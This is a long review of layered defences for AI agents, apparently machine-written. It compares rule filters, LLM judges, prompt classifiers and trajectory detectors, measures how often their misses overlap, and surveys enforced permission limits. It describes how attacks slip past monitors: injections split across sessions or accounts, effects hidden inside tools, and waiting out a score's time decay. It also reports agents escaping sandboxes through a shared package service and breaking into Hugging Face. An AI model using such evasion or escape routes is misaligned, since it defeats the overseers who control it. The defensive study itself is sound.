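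Pooling the three test sets also makes the rules look more independent than they are within each set. The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in the unfamiliar 189-action set (52.9 per cent, as Yang had reported before), while Yang's figures imply that Opus missed only one. In the other two sets, the rules missed about 6 per cent and Opus missed 58 actions. If misses were independent within each set, the rules and Opus would both have missed about four actions overall, but they both missed seven. Yang's adjustment for the test set gives odds ratios between 1.7 and 4.0 for the four pairs. None differs significantly from 1, but all are above it, which suggests some overlap. For Haiku and Opus, the adjusted ratio is still 13.

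The unfamiliar set also shows that a second layer needs to be effective as well as independent. Yang's figures imply that the four judges missed one, four, one and three of the set's 87 dangerous actions. The rules caught two of those nine misses, both by Haiku. Yang warns that a layer missing 53 per cent of attacks lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are independent.

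Yang then tried the layers on 558 risky shell scripts from RedCode, a benchmark by another team. The rules missed 77 per cent and the judges 60 to 73 per cent. On a scale where 0 means the layers' misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rules with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own test sets. Two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Rules still complemented a judge better than a second judge did, but their advantage had fallen by about half. A company whose agents do unfamiliar work should probably expect results closer to these.

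Yang could not determine why the judges miss the same attacks. The difficulty of the attacks explains between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers Yang uses to measure difficulty and on what counts as a miss. A shared weakness to encoded or indirect commands seems unlikely, because two judges missed these together less often than plain commands.

### What a layer adds to a stack

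A layer's own miss rate poorly predicted its value in a stack. Yang formed the four possible stacks of three judges, added another layer to each, and counted the dangerous actions that only the new layer caught. The totals cover all four stacks, so one action can count up to four times.

A layer can also return "review", which sends the action to a person. Yang calculated every result twice, once counting reviews as catches and once as misses. Reviews count as catches in the figures so far, except in the RedCode results and the range of 0.86 to 1.10 quoted with them. They count as misses there and in the miss rates in the next table.

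| Added layer | Its own miss rate | New catches, review as a miss | New catches, review as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule engine with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

If a review counts as a miss, the rule engine and the average judge miss almost the same share of attacks, but adding the rule engine to a stack of three judges catches about four times as many extra attacks as adding the fourth judge. All four judges together missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, and adding the rules reduced that to two. The three-judge stacks missed 98 dangerous actions in total, of which the rules caught 88 per cent. The rules catch 86 per cent of dangerous actions overall, so the two rates are close, as we would expect if the rules' errors were largely unrelated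 to the judges' errors.

The extra cloud rules reduced the rule engine's miss rate by a fifth but did not lower the miss rate of any stack. In the unfamiliar set, the judges had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules caught. A developer who tested the rule engine alone would have seen a clear improvement and might not have tested the full stack. This result comes from one rule pack and fewer than 20 actions, so other packs may do better.

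How reviews are counted mattered most for GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if reviews count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they count as misses. When Yang added GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges, it seemed to catch 21 more actions, but it blocked only 13 of them. The choice of how to count reviews reversed or weakened five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them as catches favoured GPT-5.5 each time.

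Neither count is right for every company, because Yang did not test human reviewers. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. If reviewers refused the same share of these 47 actions, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be 8.7 per cent. A company should therefore treat a review as closer to a miss than to a catch, unless it knows that its reviewers are careful.

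### Seven defences around one chat model

The actions in Yang's test stayed the same whatever the defences did. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead studied an attacker who adapts, using 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. They chose a weakly protected model because nobody can measure joint failures if attacks almost never succeed.

They tested seven defences:

- two filters that look for unusual text
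- an eight-billion-parameter guard model that classifies prompts and answers
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the chat model's hidden states
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- a wrapper that sends several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority

The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

| Question | What stays the same | Main result |
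|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful request past both defences, with a different prompt for each? | The request | No pair overlaps clearly more than two attacks on the undefended model |
| Does the same prompt get past both defences? | The prompt | Four of the seven defences change almost nothing |
| How often does an attack on the assembled stack succeed? | Neither | Six layers let through more than their separate results predict |

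The identity above applies only to whether both defences miss the same prompt. Two defences can both be vulnerable to the same request through different prompts, each of which the other defence would have caught.

For the question about requests, the pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Much of this overlap comes from the requests themselves, because some are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly attacked the bare model as a no-defence control, two independent runs correlated at 0.62 on average, with three estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. The largest pair correlation was only 0.026 above that average. Adjusting for the difficulty of the requests removed 71 per cent of the average correlation between defences. The defences still aren't independent, but the experiment gives no reason to blame any particular pairing.

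The prompt test ran 800 attack prompts through every defence. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked any of them. Two other defences blocked only 7 and 30. Comparison with the bare model showed that these defences were doing little or nothing at their chosen thresholds. Without that comparison, the results could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a shared blind spot.

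Blocking many prompts doesn't guarantee protection either. On the better-protected Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its results correlated at 0.965 with those from having no defence.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three numbers for the assembled stack. The prediction in the table is the share of requests that got past every layer when the researchers tested each layer alone.

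| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both text filters | 65% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Both probes | 67% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| One probe and the refusal prompt | 67% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| One text filter and the altered copies | 59% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack improved on its strongest layer by about seven percentage points, less than the predicted 17. In the full stack, the guard model provided nearly all the protection, and the difference between 2.3 and 3.0 per cent is two attacks out of 300.

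Multiplying the six layers' separate attack success rates would have given a far worse prediction, about 14 per cent. Attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time with no defence, so even a layer that does nothing has a rate of 74 per cent. Multiplying these rates therefore counts the chat model's own refusals again for every layer.

Chance in the attack explains much of the gap between prediction and measurement, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between layers. If an attack succeeds on 74 per cent of requests and two runs correlate at 0.62, both runs will succeed on about 67 per cent. The prediction for two layers that do nothing is therefore 67 per cent, although an attacker facing them would still succeed 74 per cent of the time. The four pairs show gaps of about this size, seven points. Alotaibi and Ahmed's practical advice to test the assembled stack holds under either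 explanation.

The false refusals are better evidence of interaction between layers, because the harmless prompts were fixed. Of 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, the seven layers refused 60 between them when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, made up of those 60 and another 23 that no single layer had refused. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. To explain the extra refusals, Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the refusal prompt and the altered copies, which change what the model generates and can together cause refusals that neither causes alone. This cannot happen in a stack where every layer only allows or blocks a fixed input.

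### Reconciling the two studies

Yang found pairs of layers whose misses were close to independent, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found pairs that were no better than one layer. Both results can be true because the studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Yang | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Rules and LLM judges that each read one proposed action | Filters, probes, a guard model and wrappers around one chat model |
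| Attacks | Fixed | Adapted to each defence |
| Unit | The same action for every layer | A request, a prompt or a whole stack |
| Can one layer change what another receives? | No | Yes |

The rules in Yang's test caught 87 per cent of the dangerous actions, so combining them with another layer could help. Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's defences stopped almost nothing once the attacker adapted to them, and a layer like that isn't useful whatever its correlation with the others. Even their guard model, which let 3 per cent of attacks succeed, let 19 per cent succeed when they changed the method of attack. A correlation or an equivalent number of layers therefore applies only to the attacks used to calculate it.

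Yang writes that the judges' correlations match those of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The resemblance means little because those correlations came from different prompts for the same request, while Yang's come from identical actions. The newer version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study also shows that two attacks on a model with no defences can correlate just as strongly.

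### Prompt-level defences with trajectory detectors

Neither study included a trajectory detector. No published study appears to report which individual attacks a prompt classifier and a trained trajectory detector both miss.

Chennabasappa and colleagues' test of LlamaFirewall comes closest. AlignmentCheck is a prompted judge rather than a trained detector, but it reads the agent's earlier actions. The published rates imply that, of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, PromptGuard 2 missed about 43 per cent, AlignmentCheck missed 16 per cent and both missed 10 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 7 per cent. The correlation is about 0.17, and the pair is worth about 1.7 layers, where the minimum for these miss rates is 1.36. Their misses therefore overlap somewhat, but less than those of Yang's two judges. The test used a single style of attack,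 in which the injected text was present for a classifier to find.

King and colleagues tested a different pair of layers. They ran Cisco's scanner, which applies text rules to the descriptions of an agent's tools, on sessions with tampered tools, and compared its results with those of four detectors that score whole sessions. The scanner missed 615 of the 731 attacks. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

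| Session detector | Misses alone | Misses with the scanner | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 57 | 49 | 48 | 0.01 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | 61 | 51 | 51 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B as a judge | 196 | 155 | 165 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 14 | 13 | 12 | 0.03 |

The scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of the attacks and 16.3 per cent of the other sessions, so it did no better than chance. Its misses look almost independent of the detectors' misses because a layer that flags sessions at random is independent of every other layer. King and colleagues conclude that the scanner complements the detectors because the two use different evidence. But the scanner caught eight of XGBoost's 57 misses by luck, and it also flagged about one in six harmless sessions.

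The detectors also had the operating system's record of each session, which most companies don't collect, and they scored each session only after it ended. The result therefore doesn't help much in predicting how a prompt classifier would work with a detector that has to decide before the agent sends an email.

Some evidence suggests that a prompt classifier and a trajectory detector would have difficulty with the same attacks. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a trajectory detector that missed 12 attacks in its test. In eight, the agent acted on the injection only after a delay, and in three it followed the attacker only in part. In nine of the 12, the tool result that was supposed to carry the injection contained no readable instruction, so a prompt classifier would have had nothing to find there either. *DriftNet* attributes these nine partly to errors in the generated data, so the two layers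 may share fewer misses on real attacks.

### An experiment to measure the overlap

The missing experiment needs no new method, only recorded sessions and two layers that judge all of them:

1. **Sessions.** Record several agent models with blocking switched off. Include attacks that need one step and attacks spread over many, from web pages and from a user's account, as well as harmless sessions that resemble them. *AgentDrift* already labels each step and includes failed attacks and difficult harmless sessions, but its sessions are synthetic, so it should not be the only source.
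2. **Attacks that work.** Calculate the miss rates only on attacks that achieved their goal. The crude detector in *AgentDrift* flagged 18.7 per cent of failed attacks, against 10.5 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions, because the injected text was still in the record. Counting those alarms as catches would credit the detector with stopping attacks that had already failed.
3. **Timing.** Run both layers before every action, and count an alarm as a catch only if it comes before the harmful action. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited score finished sessions, so they would first have to work on partial ones.
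4. **Thresholds.** Set each layer's threshold on separate harmless sessions, so that each flags the same share of them, for example 1 per cent.
5. **Counts.** For each kind of attack, report how many both layers caught, how many only one caught and how many neither caught. The correlation and the equivalent number of layers follow from these four counts. If a layer can refer an action to a person, report the counts both ways.
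6. **Comparisons.** Measure two prompt classifiers together and two trajectory detectors together, to find out whether mixing the kinds helps. Include a layer that raises alarms at random, which would expose a result like the scanner's.
7. **The assembled stack.** Switch blocking on and run the agents again, since an agent that meets a refusal may try something else.

In the main test, the detector should not use the classifier's score as a feature, because that would build in a correlation between the two. Testing a second version that does use the score could then show whether the extra information is worth the added correlation.

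Counting only successful attacks matters for the classifier too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that injections missed by two production classifiers succeeded 39 to 44 per cent of the time, and those they caught would have succeeded 37 to 46 per cent of the time. The missed injections were evidently about as dangerous as the caught ones.

Separate results for each kind of attack are essential, because the correlation between the layers' errors across all attacks depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. A test set with equal numbers of one-message and multi-step attacks could give a negative correlation, as in the invented example, even if the layers' errors are independent within each kind. A company that faces mostly one kind of attack would not get the benefit of that negative correlation.

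The experiment would need about 780 successful attacks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. In the AgentDojo recordings used for LlamaFirewall, 17.6 per cent of attempts succeeded, so 780 successes would require about 4,500 attempts. A company that already runs agents at scale could easily record that many sessions, then score the recordings with both layers as often as needed.

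## Attacks and failures that all the layers miss

A better detector might catch some attacks that two layers both miss, but other attacks leave no evidence in anything the layers examine. The table compares how the three kinds of layer handle eight threats. It assumes that the rule filter and the prompt classifier each judge one item at a time, and that the trajectory detector scores the tool record of one session.

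| Threat | Rule filter | Prompt classifier | Trajectory detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection with a familiar phrase | Yes: a pattern matches | Yes: its training data contain similar texts | Sometimes: only once the agent acts on it |
| Injection written as ordinary advice | No: no pattern matches | Sometimes: at a threshold that also flags harmless advice | Sometimes: if the later steps are unusual |
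| Attack spread over one session | No: each step passes alone | No: each text is harmless | Often: the record connects the steps |
| Harm in one ordinary-looking action | Sometimes: if somebody wrote a rule for that action | No: the text is harmless | No: earlier steps give no warning |
| Instruction stored in one session and used in another | Sometimes: if the stored text matches a pattern | Sometimes: if it checks text entering or leaving memory | No: neither session contains both events |
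| Activity divided among accounts or agents | No: each request is permissible | No: each text is harmless | No: each session holds one fragment |
| Effects inside a tool's own program | No: the call's arguments don't mention them | No: there is no text to score | No: the tool record omits them |
| Action normal in form but unauthorised | Sometimes: if the permission exists as a rule | No: the text doesn't prove who approved it | Sometimes: if the record includes approvals |

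None of the three layers has the information needed to detect divided activity or effects inside a tool. A fourth layer of the same kind would not help, even if it made different errors from the other three, because it would lack the same information.

### One ordinary action

Suppose the payroll clerk receives a form with an employee's new bank details and asks the office assistant to enter them. The assistant makes one call to the payroll system. If the form is forged, the employee's next salary goes to a thief. The clerk asked for exactly this call, the form contains no instructions to the assistant, and no earlier step in the session is suspicious.

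A rule could hold every change of bank details until somebody confirms it with the employee by phone, as careful offices did before they had agents. The rule works because it doesn't depend on telling a forged form from a genuine one.

The payroll email from the earlier example also looks normal, but nobody authorised it. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, call the agent's mistake "authority confusion", meaning that the agent treats something it has read as permission to act. Permission to send salaries to an address has to come from the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent, not from the web page that supplied the address. Tracing the address to its source does not show whether the email is authorised, because the agent may have copied it correctly from a genuine document and the recipient may still have no right to the data.

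### Several sessions, accounts or agents

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four guardrails on stored injections. The guardrails detected 0.0 to 14.8 per cent of the injections when they were first introduced and 0.4 to 36.2 per cent when they reappeared in a later session.

A detector that is given the history of all sessions still has to find the relevant parts. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with two sets of 54 scenarios. The second set includes attacks that a program had reworded so that no single session would reveal them. One judge read each session separately, and another read the complete log in order. Both judges' recall was about half as high on the second set as on the first. The second judge failed to connect the evidence even though the complete log fitted easily into the model's context window.

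A third design kept at most 50 of the most suspicious fragments in memory and passed them to the same model. It was the only design whose recall held up on both sets. This suggests that selecting evidence matters more than storing all of it, but the test is too small to settle the question. It used one family of models and unrefined prompts, and only 12 of the scenarios were undetectable within a single session. Azarafrooz also points out that a judge that reads the complete log faces a new risk, because harmless messages from separate sessions can combine into an injection against the judge.

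Such attacks have happened in practice. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion. Azarafrooz says the attackers spread the work over many sessions and subagents, and convinced the agent it was doing authorised security testing.

If an attacker divides the work among independent agents, each guardrail receives only part of it. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes a guardrail that flags one suspicious call, slows down that session and closes the case, while the rest of the campaign continues elsewhere. The paper proposes a second-stage program at the proxy to link such events across sessions. The program supplements the session checks and can link only traffic that passes through the proxy.

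Linking accounts is harder, because Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that it is impossible to tell from request records alone which accounts pool their answers. They suggest reliable links between identities, permissions limited to a specific purpose, or control over how people use the answers. A company whose staff log in with verified accounts already has much of the identity linking it needs, unlike a public service that lets anyone open an account.

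According to *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), monitoring across sessions would also require an operator to keep and search ordinary users' sensitive histories, which raises questions of consent, retention and access. The paper presents its own search method as an aid to monitoring and triage, not as a complete defence.

### Effects below the tool record

A tool record contains the call and the result, but not everything the tool did in between. One of Qin and colleagues' test cases involves a script that packages a skill (a reusable set of instructions and files for an agent). In one run, the call that started the script looked like part of the task, but the script also removed the safety instructions from a configuration file.

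The operating system's record can reveal such a change, as King and colleagues' tests with tampered tools showed. It also contains thousands of routine events, which somebody has to connect to the agent's decisions. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, built a system called AScope to do this:

1. It collects the agents' messages and tool calls, along with process, file and network events from the kernel, and aligns the two records by time.
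2. It joins them into a graph. The nodes are agents, processes, files and network addresses, and the edges are events such as "process reads file".
3. A language model marks sensitive items, such as passwords. Each event $e_i$ then gets a risk weight $w(e_i)$, which depends on those items, the type of operation and whether the destination is trusted.
4. AScope scores each path through the graph and sends the highest-scoring ones to a second language model. This model checks whether the path departs from the user's task, sends sensitive data to an untrusted destination or gains privileges without permission.

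For a path of $m$ events at times $t_1$ to $t_m$, the score is

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,t_m - t_i}\, w(e_i), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Unless $\gamma$ is 1, earlier events count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 per minute, a payroll read half an hour before the email would keep 4 per cent of its weight. This decay stops old routine events from dominating the score, but it also helps an attacker who waits.

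Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios with about 2,000 log entries each. It found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes across the scenarios, with two false alarms, for an F1 of 85.3 per cent. When the language model received the raw logs without the graph, F1 was 21.9 per cent. AScope did worse at reconstructing complete attack paths, recovering 13 of 23 with three false ones, for an F1 of 66.7 per cent.

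The large gain from the graph shows that organising the logs helps, but not how much the kernel events contributed, because Cai and colleagues didn't build the same graph without them. King and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because they ran the same detectors with and without the operating system's record. All ten of AScope's scenarios contain attacks, so they can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate on harmless sessions.

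Cai and colleagues also compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, LlamaFirewall's judge, on 645 AgentDojo recordings, which have no kernel events. Both used the same language model, and each caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks. Of the other 357 recordings, AScope flagged 81 and AlignmentCheck flagged 35. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, because the test counted a recording as an attack only if the attacker reached the goal. Even so, AScope's extra components gave it no advantage when it had only the tool record.

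AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds per scenario, depending on the language model. Building the graph took less than 20 milliseconds, and running the language models accounted for almost all the rest. A host could delay an occasional large payment for a minute or more, but not every tool call. For most agents, reconstruction is therefore more useful for finding out what an attack affected than for preventing it.

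### Limits that don't depend on recognising an attack

A company can also limit what the agent is able to do, so that an undetected attack causes less harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, recommends treating the agent's model as an untrusted program. It examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control the flow of information in all of them, and excessive privileges in at least six.

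Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions it needs. If the clerk asks for a summary of a web page, the assistant needs to read the web but doesn't need the payroll file or email. With those tools switched off, the page's advice would have no effect. Phone apps work similarly, but an app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. An agent's task comes from the user in ordinary language and can change, so a person or another model has to turn each request into a list of permissions.

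Isolation restricts a program even if its activity is missing from the tool record. A tampered payroll tool that runs without network access cannot send the file to an outside server. But the isolation has to cover every route out. During internal evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape partly to a lack of complete mediation, the principle that every request must pass a check. The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf. The paths that guardscope found outside the usual controls are the same kind of weakness.

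Information-flow tracking labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. If the labels stay with the data in memory and files, it can connect events that a session-based detector would treat separately. In one of Azarafrooz's examples, an agent reads a secret in one session, summarises it in harmless-sounding prose in another and sends the summary outside in a third. If the summary kept the label "secret", the host could block the third step without access to the first two sessions.

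Language models make the labels hard to maintain. A model mixes everything in its context, so the cautious assumption is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs:

$$L(\text{output}) = \bigcup_i L(\text{input}_i).$$

Once the office assistant has read the web page and the payroll file, everything it writes is labelled both untrusted and confidential, including a reminder about lunch. Security researchers call this "label explosion". The monthly email to the accountant would need an explicit exception, known as declassification. This is easy to write for one known recipient, but much harder when the agent has to decide during the task which facts it may share with whom.

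### Authorisation at the moment of action

Qin and colleagues built AIRGuard, a runtime guard that checks permission just before each tool call. It translates the call into a standard form that gives the capability, the target, the expected effect and the source that prompted the call. It then compares these with a record of who granted permission, to whom, for which targets and for how long. A web page cannot grant permission. A single step can have narrower permissions than the whole task, but never wider ones.

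For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. A high estimate can lead to a stricter response, but a low one cannot authorise an action that the permission record doesn't cover. AIRGuard can allow the call, ask the user, run the action in a sandbox or block it. It is also partly a trajectory detector, because it keeps a history and can respond to sequences such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

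Qin and colleagues compared using the guard with writing the guard's policy into the agent's prompt. They tested an agent running GPT-5.4-mini on 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks from DTAP-150, which covers file, code, finance, legal and telecom tasks.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 17% | 86% |
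| Runtime guard | 4% | 75% |

The prompt stopped five attacks out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The guard's effect is too large to explain by chance, and it makes sense that the guard did better, because the prompt relies on the manipulated model to follow the policy. But the guard kept the agent from completing about one in eight of the harmless tasks that it would otherwise have completed. If one session in 1,000 were an attack like these, the guard would block about 600 harmless tasks for every attack it stopped.

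The loss was between 12 and 18 percentage points with three other models on the same tasks. It was at most four points on AgentTrap, a benchmark of malicious skills and helper files, where attack success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 36.3 to 5.5 per cent. The loss evidently depends on how well the permissions fit the work. In one AgentTrap case, AIRGuard stopped a malicious script from adding a hidden note to a presentation, but it also refused to let the agent read the workspace folder, and the user got no presentation.

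A guard that checks permissions must still judge which actions are dangerous. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded with two GPT models, 11 got through because the guard did not recognise the decisive action as dangerous. AIRGuard also cannot check side effects hidden inside a tool server. If an attacker types requests from the clerk's account, permissions based on the user's task would cover the attacker's requests too. Only a company policy that also applies to the clerk, such as a list of approved recipients for payroll data, would stop that version of the attack.

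### Detection or enforced limits

Researchers disagree about how much a defence should rely on detection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports using models to plan and to assess risk, but argues that an independent check must authorise protected actions. An attacker can look for inputs that fool a language model used as a monitor, while an explicit policy, such as AgentTrust's rules, is predictable and easier to audit. If the enforcement works, tightening the policy cannot permit something it used to forbid, whereas retraining a detector can make it miss attacks it used to catch.

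In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security company Concentric AI, similarly says that guardrails reduce the rate of bad outcomes but never to zero. He adds that an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read.

One objection is that a capable agent will eventually find a way around any limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the OpenAI agents escaped because the limits were incomplete, not because limits cannot work. That is a fair account of the incident, but the general claim is hard to test, because any escape can be explained afterwards as a gap in the limits.

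In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) raise two other objections to strict limits. First, harm can build up from permitted actions. For example, an injected log entry might get an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. Second, strict limits can stop agents from doing useful work, an effect they measured on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for two of them: DTap, which covers 14 fields of work, and AgentDyn, which contains open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way.

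| Defence | DTap: attack success | DTap: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Tool Filter: only selected tools | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL: untrusted text kept apart from privileged actions | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Progent: a policy check on each call | 31.1% | 77.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
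| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

On AgentDyn, the three strict defences stopped nearly all attacks but also nearly all legitimate work. But on AgentDojo, whose tasks are more predictable, adding Progent to an agent cut the attack success rate from 62.5 to 7.1 per cent, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 86.0 to 80.9 per cent.

RATION is meant as a more flexible alternative. Before the task starts, a language model extracts fixed limits from the user's request, such as the permitted email recipient or a maximum number of messages. RATION adds a list of tools that similar tasks have used. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed, usually at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs. RATION blocks any call that breaks a fixed limit or uses an unlisted tool. If the agent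 exceeds a threshold, it only has to reconsider its next action, and the threshold rises by half.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that the fixed limits accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions reduced attack success from 53.7 to 22.4 per cent, limits on totals reduced it to 9.1 per cent, the tool list to 5.9 per cent and the behavioural thresholds to 1.4 per cent. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds made no difference to attack success. The results are therefore good evidence for fitting limits to the task and for counting actions over a session, but much weaker evidence for detecting unusual behaviour.

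Most of the authors work at Perplexity, which developed RATION, and they took the earlier runs from the same benchmarks they used for testing. A company with a new agent would have no earlier runs to draw on. Attackers who adapt to a known defence, including RATION, do better than fixed test sets suggest.

Both sides want code outside the agent's model to enforce the limits, so they disagree less than they first appear to. The harder problem is deciding what those limits should be. If a language model writes them from the user's request, it can misread the request just as a detector can misread an attack, and the host will then reliably enforce the wrong limits.

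Enforced limits should therefore come first where a company can specify permissions in advance, such as who may receive payroll data. Detection is more useful where permissions must be broad. The clerk must be able to change bank details, so no limit on the clerk's permissions would stop a single forged form. But if the office normally changes one account a month and the assistant changes six in an afternoon, a trajectory detector with access to that history could hold the last few changes until somebody has phoned the employees.
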